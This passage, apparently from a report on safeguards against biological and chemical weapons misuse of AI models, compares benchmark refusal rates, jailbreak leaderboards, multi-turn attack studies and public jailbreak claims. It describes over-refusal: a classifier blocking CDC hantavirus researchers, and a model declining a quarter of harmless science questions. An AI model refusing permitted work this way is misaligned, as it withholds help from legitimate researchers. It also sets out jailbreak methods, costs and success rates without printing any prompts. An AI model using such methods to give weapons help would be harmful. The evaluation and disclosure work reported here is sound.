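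The two toxin cases show a limit that Anthropic chose for its classifiers, which mainly keep novices from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. That is the concern of the company's lower danger threshold. The researchers in both cases were professionals working on new compounds with possible medical uses. A stricter classifier would not solve the problem, because requests for a painkiller and a poison may look nearly the same. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users, and that it needs to keep some records to detect misuse. Fable 5 already restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

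None of this shows that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported countries, which is prohibited whatever the request. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. "Misuse" is a strong word for some of the five cases, though the attempts to hide who was asking are suspicious. In the toxin case, the researcher also told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in official progress reports.

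Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and research techniques, partly to protect the scientists. In the chikungunya case, the companies and authorities it alerted may be able to confirm parts of the story, but none appears to have done so publicly. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, relies on Anthropic's own account of the cases. It also mentions that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gave it a reason to look vigilant. But Anthropic also disclosed how quickly the banned operator returned, which a company that only wanted to look vigilant would probably have left out.

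### OpenAI's bans

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). According to the report, ChatGPT gave some of them instructions at the level of a high-school student, and OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The public learned of the bans from this report, which relied largely on unnamed sources, including current and former employees of AI companies.

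If this is accurate, the early layers failed, and account review caught the users only after they had received their answers. "Hundreds" includes only the users OpenAI knew about, and the number it missed is unknown. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the queries concerned poisons. Such queries are serious, but someone who asks about poisoning one person, or who is writing a crime novel, poses a very different danger from someone planning an epidemic.

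OpenAI also said that it refers cases to law enforcement when it finds a credible real-world danger. Reporting everyone who asks an alarming question would make little sense, since most are probably curious and too many reports could make the few that matter harder to find. But OpenAI apparently decided by itself that none of these hundreds of people met its standard. An outside reviewer could check that decision by reading the conversations, without making them public.

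According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals might block health researchers. Employees meanwhile kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. The executives' concern was reasonable, since a strict setting can block many harmless requests, but refusing less often also meant accepting more dangerous answers.

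The experts reviewed the conversations, so this is stronger evidence than a screenshot from an anonymous user, but Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. That may be right for someone who can find and understand the correct book, but Pearl overlooks how a chatbot could help everyone else by answering repeated questions.

### Blocked during an outbreak

False blocks rarely make the news, so there is less evidence about them than about dangerous answers. The best-known example comes from The Next Web, which reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak of hantavirus, a group of viruses that people usually catch from rodents. The article gives the incident one sentence, apparently taken from the *Wall Street Journal*, and leaves out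 what the researchers asked, which model they used and whether the block delayed their work.

An ordinary user, pell, described something similar in a May 2026 forum post, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. The post includes a notice that offered to continue the chat with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the behaviour it describes would fit a classifier with a wide safety margin. Sonnet 4 was also one of the models used in the bird flu case, and Anthropic considered it too weak to give a bird flu researcher much help.

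An outbreak worsens the trade-off between stopping attackers and answering harmless questions. Doctors, officials and the public ask many more questions about the virus, while the number of would-be attackers probably changes little. If harmless questions about hantavirus rise from 1,000 a day to 50,000 and the classifier blocks 10% of them, daily false blocks rise from 100 to 5,000, at a time when delays matter most. The developer could relax the classifier for that virus, but this would relax it for attackers too. Approved access for public health agencies would avoid the problem if the developer had vetted them before the outbreak.

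## Measuring how hard safeguards are to get past

A developer that tightens or relaxes a classifier needs to know how much protection it has gained or lost. A yes-or-no answer on whether the safeguards work doesn't show this, because the same safeguards can stop a casual user and fail against someone with more skill, time or money. The field has no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or how they compare across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. NTI (2026), a security nonprofit with a working group on biological evaluations, says that each result describes one system under one test procedure. The system includes any filters and tools around the model, and the procedure includes the questions, the tester's access and budget, and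 the scoring. Changing any of these can alter the result.

Testers usually measure what share of attempts succeed, whether one method works across a whole domain, or how much effort an attacker needs. The success rate can mislead on its own. If a weapons project needs 20 answers and one attempt in ten succeeds, the attacker needs about 200 attempts, which gives account reviewers many chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak that works 80% of the time, the attacker needs only about 25. But that jailbreak is much less of a threat if it takes a team of experts several months to find.

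### Asking without a jailbreak

The simplest test is to ask dangerous questions openly and count the refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) did this with 52 models from ten developers. The SecureBio team used 542 questions written by 15 specialists with PhDs. It thinks models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous topics and 149 cover dual-use research, which the team thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss. The other 144 are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous topic, and the team thinks models should answer them all. The team asked each model every question ten times, and a jury of three AI models judged whether the answers contained the requested information.

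The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model. The harmless questions it didn't answer were mostly on topics close to the dangerous ones.

The team tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026, with the same questions and grading:

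| Model | Dangerous questions refused, May | Dangerous questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Three of the four models changed by at least 12 percentage points within weeks, although their names stayed the same. None of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model in May, but almost all of them did by July, so Google had apparently added one. Gemini's score on the harmless questions barely changed. This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes add protection without blocking much more legitimate science. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* announces a public tracker that will repeat the test as models change.

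The overall refusal score combines the 249 most dangerous questions with 149 dual-use ones. A model that refused all of the first group and answered all of the second would score 63%, but so could a model that wrongly answered many questions on the most dangerous topics. The overall score also doesn't show a weakness that the models share. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety. That topic accounted for more than 40% of the wrongly answered questions even among the four strictest models.

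BioTIER doesn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. It also doesn't score whether answers are correct, so a model that gives confident but wrong answers fails just as one that gives expert help does. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on access to information, not as a measure of uplift.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests how models respond when users try to get past their safeguards. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four developers in late June and July 2026. They built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

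The requests covered chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each of these five areas had 72 requests, half of them technically specific and half more general but plainly malicious. The team first tried every attack on eight requests per area and dropped the attacks that failed on more than half. The team then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and finally on the full 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

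Without a jailbreak, the four models looked almost equally safe. Each received all 144 chemical and biological requests ten times, and the only harmful help was Grok 4.5's answer to a single biological request. With the attacks, the models separated sharply:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one | Estimated cost, chemistry | Estimated cost, biology |
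|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 | Over $14,200 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The overall cost of jailbreaking Grok, $58, is lower than the $102 for chemistry, its cheapest area by the second estimate, because the two figures are calculated differently. The $58 is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The $102 is an estimate of what one careful attacker would spend to find and confirm a first jailbreak, allowing for attacks that are near-copies of each other.

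FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain. This overstates the results, because an attack needed to be universal in only one area to count, and none of the attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

The dollar figures cover the fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They also depend on how the attacker is assumed to work. An attacker who skipped the quick first test and ran every attack on about 100 requests would pay $719 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok and about $3,300 for one of Gemini. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what a real attacker would pay, but they are a reasonable way to compare models, because the ranking stayed the same under every assumption that Timm and colleagues tried.

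The contrast between chemistry and biology is probably the most useful result for CBRN risk. Both weaker models had cheap universal jailbreaks in chemistry and none from the random search in biology. A likely reason is where the developers put their filters. When the team sent the requests without jailbreaks, this is how many a filter stopped before the model began to write:

| Model | Chemical requests blocked | Biological requests blocked |
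|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 39% | 81–83% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0–3% | 97–100% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0–3% | 81–100% |

(The ranges cover the two kinds of request.)

Three of the four developers filter biology much more heavily than chemistry, which fits the priority biology gets in safety frameworks and capability tests. GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every chemical attack, so its other safeguards must have worked. Gemini's biology result may depend on its new filter. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of BioTIER's July retest, after the filter had appeared, and the same attacks might have succeeded more often in May.

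Grok's safeguards also improved only in biology. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so.

### How the grading affects the biology result

Timm and colleagues used an AI grader because there were hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read. The grader scored each answer on whether it complied with the request, whether it stayed on the subject, and how many harmful details from a prepared list it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success.

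FAR.AI staff checked the grader against their own reading of 600 answers, and agreed with it on 89%. The grader rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it often missed real successes:

| Area | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemistry** | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| **Biology** | 0% | 33.3% |
| **All five areas** | 2.3% | 23.6% |

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. That seems right for the ranking, but the errors could greatly affect the finding that there were no universal jailbreaks in biology. If the grader missed a third of each biological attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67%, short of the 75% needed to count as universal. In chemistry, an attack would have to work on about 93% of requests to score 75%.

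The grader can't miss successes that evenly, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach 75% in biology. The error rate is also uncertain, since the staff found only 60 real biological successes to check. Even so, the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence of safety than a cost of "over $14,200" suggests. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI look more reliable. The staff read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of models on the leaderboard, and found no successful jailbreak that the grader had missed.

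Neither the grader nor the staff judged whether the answers were scientifically correct. The staff were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and looked for answers specific enough for an expert to check. The outside experts who reviewed the technical requests were less sure that the chemistry requests were clearly harmful, because the same procedures and materials often have industrial uses. A successful chemical jailbreak on the leaderboard may therefore not have given the user dangerous help.

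### What zero successes can prove

The lower bounds on cost come from a simple piece of statistics. Suppose that a tester tries 300 attacks, picked at random from a large pool, and all of them fail. If a share p of the pool works, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the pool works. For n failures, the limit is the value of p that solves:

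(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit shrinks slowly, and an attacker who can make many attempts may still succeed:

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Successes that 10,000 similar attempts could bring |
|---|---|---|
| **30** | 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| **300** | 1% | Up to 100 |
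| **3,000** | 0.1% | Up to 10 |

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5, so probably no more than about 0.3% of such attacks are. But FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test therefore can't distinguish a model with no universal jailbreaks in that pool from one with many thousands. The cost bound comes from the same result. It would have been higher if FAR.AI had tried more attacks and found nothing, so it partly measures how long the testers looked.

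The rule of three also assumes that future attackers will draw from the same pool in the same way, but a real attacker can learn from each failure. On a four-digit lock, a thief who guesses at random needs about 5,000 tries on average, while a thief who can feel a click whenever one digit is right needs at most 40, ten for each digit. If a tester makes 300 random guesses without opening the lock, that is some evidence about the first thief's chances but almost none about the second's.

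Attacker skill made a large difference even within FAR.AI's own test. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert put together. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert chose these combinations from general experience, without tuning them to a particular model or changing them in response to its answers.

FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. Adam Gleave, who leads the organisation, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading developers, that the team found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, though newer safeguards had made the work much harder. His examples are ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so the talk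 probably came before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, it would be surprising if a determined team could find no jailbreaks in either. FAR.AI showed that fixed attacks requiring little effort no longer work on these two models. This matters because many more people can use such attacks than can build ones that take a lot of work.

### How Cisco got past Claude

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) reported getting past the safeguards of all 15 closed models they tested, including several versions of Claude. Closed models are those whose developers don't publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The researchers used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks within longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to what the model wrote.

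| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on** | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off** | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Across all 15 models, the share of attacks that succeeded in conversations ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3%. Amazon's three models were easier to get past with single prompts than in conversations, so a model's score on one test doesn't reliably predict its score on the other. Changing one setting on Grok 4.1 Fast changed the success rate by 45 percentage points, and a customer who chose the model by name might not have known about this difference.

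These rates cover many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, profanity and murder. Most categories had only about five conversational attacks per model, too few to score any one model reliably on biological weapons. The 88% success rate that The Next Web's headline places beside bioweapon queries appears to be Grok's rate across all subjects. The article also reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns.

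Cisco's and FAR.AI's findings about Claude are compatible, mainly because the two studies defined success differently. Conversational attacks on the five Claude models in Cisco's study succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. A single method that worked on 16% of FAR.AI's 72 biological requests would succeed on about 12, but it would need to succeed on 54 to count as universal. Cisco's attacks could therefore succeed hundreds of times without any of them meeting FAR.AI's standard.

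Conley and Chang tested Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models, while FAR.AI tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic's CBRN classifiers aren't designed to stop profanity or hate speech, and Conley and Chang say their results don't describe finished products with content filters. Unlike FAR.AI's attackers, Cisco's could also adapt as they went.

The report about biological weapons is closer to FAR.AI's subject, but it is still consistent with the leaderboard, because a conversation can produce some information about biological weapons without producing a method of getting past safeguards that works on most requests. Someone choosing a model for a public website may care most about Cisco's rates, since one offensive answer can be embarrassing. FAR.AI's standard is more relevant to weapons that would take many correct answers to build.

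### When anyone can download the model

All the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard run on their developers' servers. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, so account checks, separate classifiers and monitoring apply only to people who use the developer's own service. Someone with a private copy can run it without these safeguards. That leaves only the model's refusal training, which isn't secure either, because they can alter the model itself.

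*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the refusals of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, for FAR.AI. The model blocked every harmful request made directly, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area, including CBRN weapons. The quickest jailbreak took about 15 minutes of work and the slowest about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The team used DeepSeek's own online service, so an attacker with a private copy would have at least as much freedom.

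DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, with no jailbreak in either case. FAR.AI chose high-risk prompts, whereas many of BioTIER's questions look like ordinary research and some are dual-use. A developer and a critic could therefore quote very different refusal rates for the same model, and both would be accurate.

Open-weight models generally scored poorly on BioTIER. The best of them in the July paper, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions. More recent results look better, though they may not be strictly comparable with July's. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* from November 2026, Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions, and one of the 12 open models in the comparison refused more. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless questions. These tests used direct questions without jailbreaks,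 and DeepSeek's collapse shows that a high refusal rate may mean little once someone tries a jailbreak.

Closed models can also be easy to jailbreak. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, described in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, found attack success rates from about 26% to 93%, which overlaps heavily with the range for closed models. The bigger difference is whether a jailbreak can be fixed once someone finds it. The developer of a closed model can fix the fault for every user, so the next attacker has to start again, but a jailbreak shared for an open model keeps working on downloaded copies for as long as they exist.

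Marshall and colleagues measured how many of BioTIER's 398 dangerous questions a user could get answered by trying several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 95.2%, and using six models raised the figure only to 97.5%. The four closed models retested in July together answered about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three had not. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if a capable, permissive open model is freely available.

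That conclusion is a little too strong, because BioTIER didn't check whether DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were right, and the best closed models may give help that no open model can yet match. Strong safeguards on those closed models give governments and laboratories a few months to prepare. The value of that time depends on how dangerous the newest capabilities are, which refusal scores can't measure.

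For open models, a capability evaluation with the refusals removed is more informative than a jailbreak test, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving the most dangerous biological material out of the training data. A jailbreak can't retrieve knowledge the model never acquired, though a capable model might infer some of it from what it did learn, and a user could supply the missing documents.

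## Why public jailbreak claims are hard to verify

Cisco and FAR.AI published how many attacks they tried and how they scored the results. Most people hear about jailbreaks through simpler announcements, in which a security company or news outlet says it got weapons instructions out of a well-known chatbot, sometimes within minutes. Outsiders have little to compare these announcements with. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism research journal from the US military academy at West Point, points out that developers measure the safety of their models privately, against standards they set themselves.

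The model probably did answer in many publicly claimed jailbreaks, but it is much harder to verify whether the answer was dangerous.

### What a claim has to establish

A claim that a jailbreak produced serious help with a weapon is really five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| | What has to be true | What would show it | The usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypass** | A named product, on known settings, gave an answer that its safeguards should have stopped | The full exchange, with the model version, date and type of account | The tester may have used a version without the public product's filters |
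| **Scope** | The developer meant the safeguards to block that content | The developer's written policy | Policies have exceptions that are easy to miss |
| **Accuracy** | The answer is correct and complete enough to use | A check by experts, or a laboratory test | A correct answer is too dangerous to print, and testing it is usually illegal |
| **Baseline** | The answer gives the user more than a search would | A comparison with people or experts who use only the internet | Almost nobody makes the comparison |
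| **Repeatability** | Other people can get the same result | The prompt and its success rate | The prompt would help attackers, and stops working once the developer fixes the fault |

Two testers can use the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers, and that a few hundred other users also had exemptions. The model has the same name for exempt users as for everyone else, so a screenshot from an exempt account would look like a classifier failure even though the classifiers weren't running.

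A jailbreak claim can also mislead people if it concerns something the safeguards were not meant to block. When Anthropic announced new protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on some questions, or to keep users from getting single, commonly available facts, and it gave a fact about sarin as an example. A user could therefore have posted a genuine answer about sarin without having found a flaw in the protections.

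News reports about jailbreaks rarely compare the model's answer with what a search engine would have found, so readers can't tell whether the answer provides any uplift.

Jailbreak claims are hard to reproduce even with the original prompt. Models answer partly at random, so a method that often works may fail on the next attempt. Developers also change their safeguards without changing the model's name, as BioTIER found when it retested four models after a few weeks. A failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the original claim was false. Outsiders who test a claim about weapons also have to break the developer's usage policy, which can get their accounts banned.

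### Why nobody can publish the best evidence

Publishing a jailbroken model's answer would let specialists check its accuracy, but if the answer is correct, publishing it would also give the instructions to everyone, including people who could never have jailbroken the model. A wrong answer is safer to publish, but it disproves the tester's claim. Testers can therefore publish evidence against their claims much more easily than evidence for them. Even a specialist's list of the mistakes could be dangerous, because a reader could use it to correct the answer.

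Readers can't verify a whole answer if the tester publishes only its harmless parts. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, one of which contains a mistake that would make the procedure fail. If the tester publishes five steps chosen at random, there is a 75% chance that all five are right, and readers will conclude that the whole answer is sound. In practice the tester would choose the most harmless steps, which are probably also the easiest to get right.

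Testing a model's instructions in a laboratory would be more convincing than reading them, but the treaties on chemical and biological weapons permit very little such testing. For example, only a few authorised facilities may make sarin, and only in small amounts. The public therefore has to rely on substitutes for laboratory tests.

The simplest substitute is the tester's own assessment of the answers. A security specialist can usually tell that a safeguard failed, but may not be able to distinguish a workable procedure from one that only reads like one, because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Words such as "viable" and "actionable" mean little unless the tester explains who made the judgement and what that person knows about chemistry or virology. The tester also chooses which answers to describe, and will naturally pick the most impressive.

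Another substitute is to have an AI model grade the answers, which is cheap and keeps dangerous text away from human readers. Anthropic uses software to assess how informative the answers are in its bounty programme, where participants sign a confidentiality agreement, try to make the model answer eight biological questions and can earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. But an informative answer can still be wrong, and an AI grader may reward the same confident detail that impresses a human amateur. Comparing each answer with the unprotected model's, as Cunningham and colleagues did, is a sensible way to measure how much the safeguards let through. However, if the unprotected model's answer is wrong, a jailbroken answer that repeats the error still gets full marks.

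Experts who read the answers in confidence are a better check. Government testers are in the strongest position because they can get access that other outsiders can't. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models, and that Anthropic let US and UK government researchers test its classifiers. With that access, a tester could find out whether a filter was running and compare a jailbroken answer with one from a model without guardrails.

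The public then gets a conclusion without the evidence, and has to trust that the experts were well chosen and saw a fair sample. Experts can also disagree, as the three chemists who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 did. And an expert may judge the science correctly but misjudge what a beginner could do with it, as the virologists did when they forecast the results of the Active Site trial.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, supports its findings with much more evidence than most jailbreak claims offer. In spring 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained plans for conventional attacks, none of them chemical or biological. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. They also found that the information wasn't new,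 but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. However, GAO concealed which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to compare developers. The method would also be harder to apply to a nerve agent or a virus, because investigators can't confirm a recipe through surveillance.

A developer's logs are the best evidence that a bypass happened, because they can show the exact exchange, the model version and whether a classifier intervened. But they can't show that the answer was correct, and the developer has an interest in finding that it was wrong. The logs may also omit some business customers' conversations. Developers vary in how thoroughly they search their logs. Anthropic could describe weeks of activity by the biology users it investigated in 2026, but it said in its February risk report that it had given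 less priority to searching stored conversations for jailbreaks because it had not found the results useful enough.

The developer's findings may also stay private. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document that contains company secrets and information that could help attackers. Both are legitimate reasons for secrecy, but readers can't tell which one explains a given gap.

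### Sarin and Claude Opus 4

Within days of Claude Opus 4's release in May 2025, several people announced that they had jailbroken it and obtained instructions for making sarin. One team, from FAR.AI, said it had needed six hours and presented the result as a failure of the protections that Anthropic had just introduced against CBRN weapons.

The claim was wrong about which weapons the new safeguards covered. Most of Anthropic's announcement was about CBRN weapons in general, but the company specified in a footnote that the new measures would at first cover only biological weapons, which it believed accounted for the vast majority of the risk, so the classifiers were not yet meant to stop questions about sarin. FAR.AI had still found a fault, because Anthropic also trained its models to refuse dangerous chemical requests, and that training had failed. This result was much less surprising,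 though, because Anthropic had never relied on refusal training alone to stop a determined attacker.

When a reader pointed out the footnote in an online discussion, a member of the FAR.AI team agreed, apologised for the confusion and said the team had missed the footnote and had not meant to mislead anyone. The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic's main text refers to CBRN weapons throughout and even uses sarin in an example. A limit this important belonged in the main text. But the correction appeared in a comment thread, where far fewer people would have seen it than the original claim.

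Readers also doubted that the instructions would work. One asked whether they would produce the weapon or simply fail, perhaps injuring the user or attracting the police first. The same reader wondered whether different versions of a jailbreak would produce different answers, leaving the user unable to tell which was right. Another thought that parts of the answer looked silly and that the user couldn't simply order the materials. These doubts are reasonable, but the readers had no more evidence than the testers did. Nobody appears to have published an expert's assessment of the full answer.

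There was also no baseline for chemistry. A commenter on *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments* noted that Anthropic had acknowledged running human uplift trials only for biology. So even if the sarin instructions were entirely correct, nobody could say how much they would have improved an amateur's chances.

Doubts about the quality of jailbroken answers are less reassuring for newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, so a critic can't assume that the jailbreak itself made an answer worse.

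FAR.AI's later work was more important than the original claim, although it got only a few lines in the same discussion. The team member wrote that FAR.AI had since found a way past the biology filters too and reported it to Anthropic, and that the flaw had been fixed. The work took around 40 hours and produced a general method for extracting information in a range of settings. This time the scope was right, since biology was the area the classifiers were meant to protect.

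The public evidence for the biological bypass is thin. It consists of the testers' word and some indirect support from Anthropic, which wrote in February 2026 that bounty hunters and outside testers had found jailbreaks since May 2025 and that it had fixed all but the most recent. Anthropic didn't name FAR.AI. Because of the fix, outsiders can no longer repeat the result on the original product.

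If the two reports are accurate, getting past the protections for biology took nearly seven times as long as getting past those for chemistry. The comparison is rough, since the hours may have been counted differently and the team may have learned from its first attempt. It still gives a better idea of what the classifiers added than the sarin claim did. It also suggests that the classifiers were a limited barrier, because 40 hours is short compared with the months that Anthropic thinks a biological weapons project would take.

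### NBC News and the several models inside ChatGPT

In October 2025, journalists published a claim that is easier to assess. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports that the journalists used one jailbreak on several OpenAI models and obtained hundreds of answers to harmful requests, including some about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

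| Model | How people could use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 tests |
| **GPT-5-mini** | ChatGPT, after a user reached a message limit | 49% |
| **o4-mini** | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| **gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b** | Free to download | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) |

The table shows why "ChatGPT" is too vague a name for the system tested. At the time, free users could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 could therefore have firmly refused a question that GPT-5-mini answered a few messages later, in what looked to the user like the same product. Someone who tested only GPT-5 would have missed this.

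NBC News made its claim more credible by also reporting the attempts that failed. GPT-5 refused all 20 times, and the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok all refused the outlet's questions about weapons. But 20 attempts is a small sample. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, GPT-5 could have had a true failure rate of up to about 14% and still have refused every time.

The success rates also cover more than weapons requests. The journalists gave defrauding a bank as an example of a request that the models would normally refuse, and they didn't publish separate rates for chemistry or biology. The 93% for o4-mini may therefore overstate or understate how often the jailbreak works on the requests that matter most for CBRN risk.

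NBC News also had an expert check some of the answers, which is unusual for a news story. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, read ten answers about biological weapons from gpt-oss-120b. She found that many of the steps looked right individually, but the model seemed to have pieced them together from separate places, so anyone who followed the whole sequence would probably fail. She also pointed out that scientists publish detailed methods so others can repeat their work, and that people can find the same information through Google.

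Her review makes the story less alarming than its headline, and NBC News was right to include it. But she reviewed only ten of the hundreds of answers from four models, and all ten came from a single downloadable model. Nobody reported a similar check for GPT-5-mini or o4-mini, the two vulnerable models in ChatGPT. Her judgement that the steps would not work together is also an informed opinion, since she presumably could not test them.

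NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI before publication. It did not publish the prompt, because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the flaw in several of the models. This was a form of coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and giving the developer time to fix it before publishing, though here the story came out before the fix was complete. OpenAI replied that such requests break its rules, that it constantly refines its models and that it runs challenges to find vulnerabilities. It doesn't seem to have disputed the results, which is some evidence that the bypass was real, but it didn't confirm them.

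Even with the prompt, a reader could have wrongly concluded that the jailbreak didn't work on GPT-5-mini. If it worked 49% of the time and each attempt was independent, there was a 13% chance that three attempts would all fail. The two downloadable models are easier to recheck because a copy saved in 2025 doesn't change. If NBC News gave a researcher the prompt in confidence, the researcher could repeat that part of the test years later, which is no longer possible for most claims about closed models.

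### AIM Intelligence and Gemini 3 Pro

AIM Intelligence, a Seoul start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has made two of the most widely repeated claims. According to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (1 December 2025), the company got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes and obtained instructions for making the smallpox virus and sarin. The article relies on a Korean newspaper, *Maeil Business Newspaper*. Its summary and main text describe the sarin material differently, so some detail may have been lost in retelling.

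The bypass is easy to believe, since Cisco's systematic tests later got past the same model's safeguards in most conversations, though those tests covered all kinds of harmful content. The five-minute figure probably leaves out the time the team had spent developing its methods on earlier models, so it doesn't show that someone without the team's experience could do the same.

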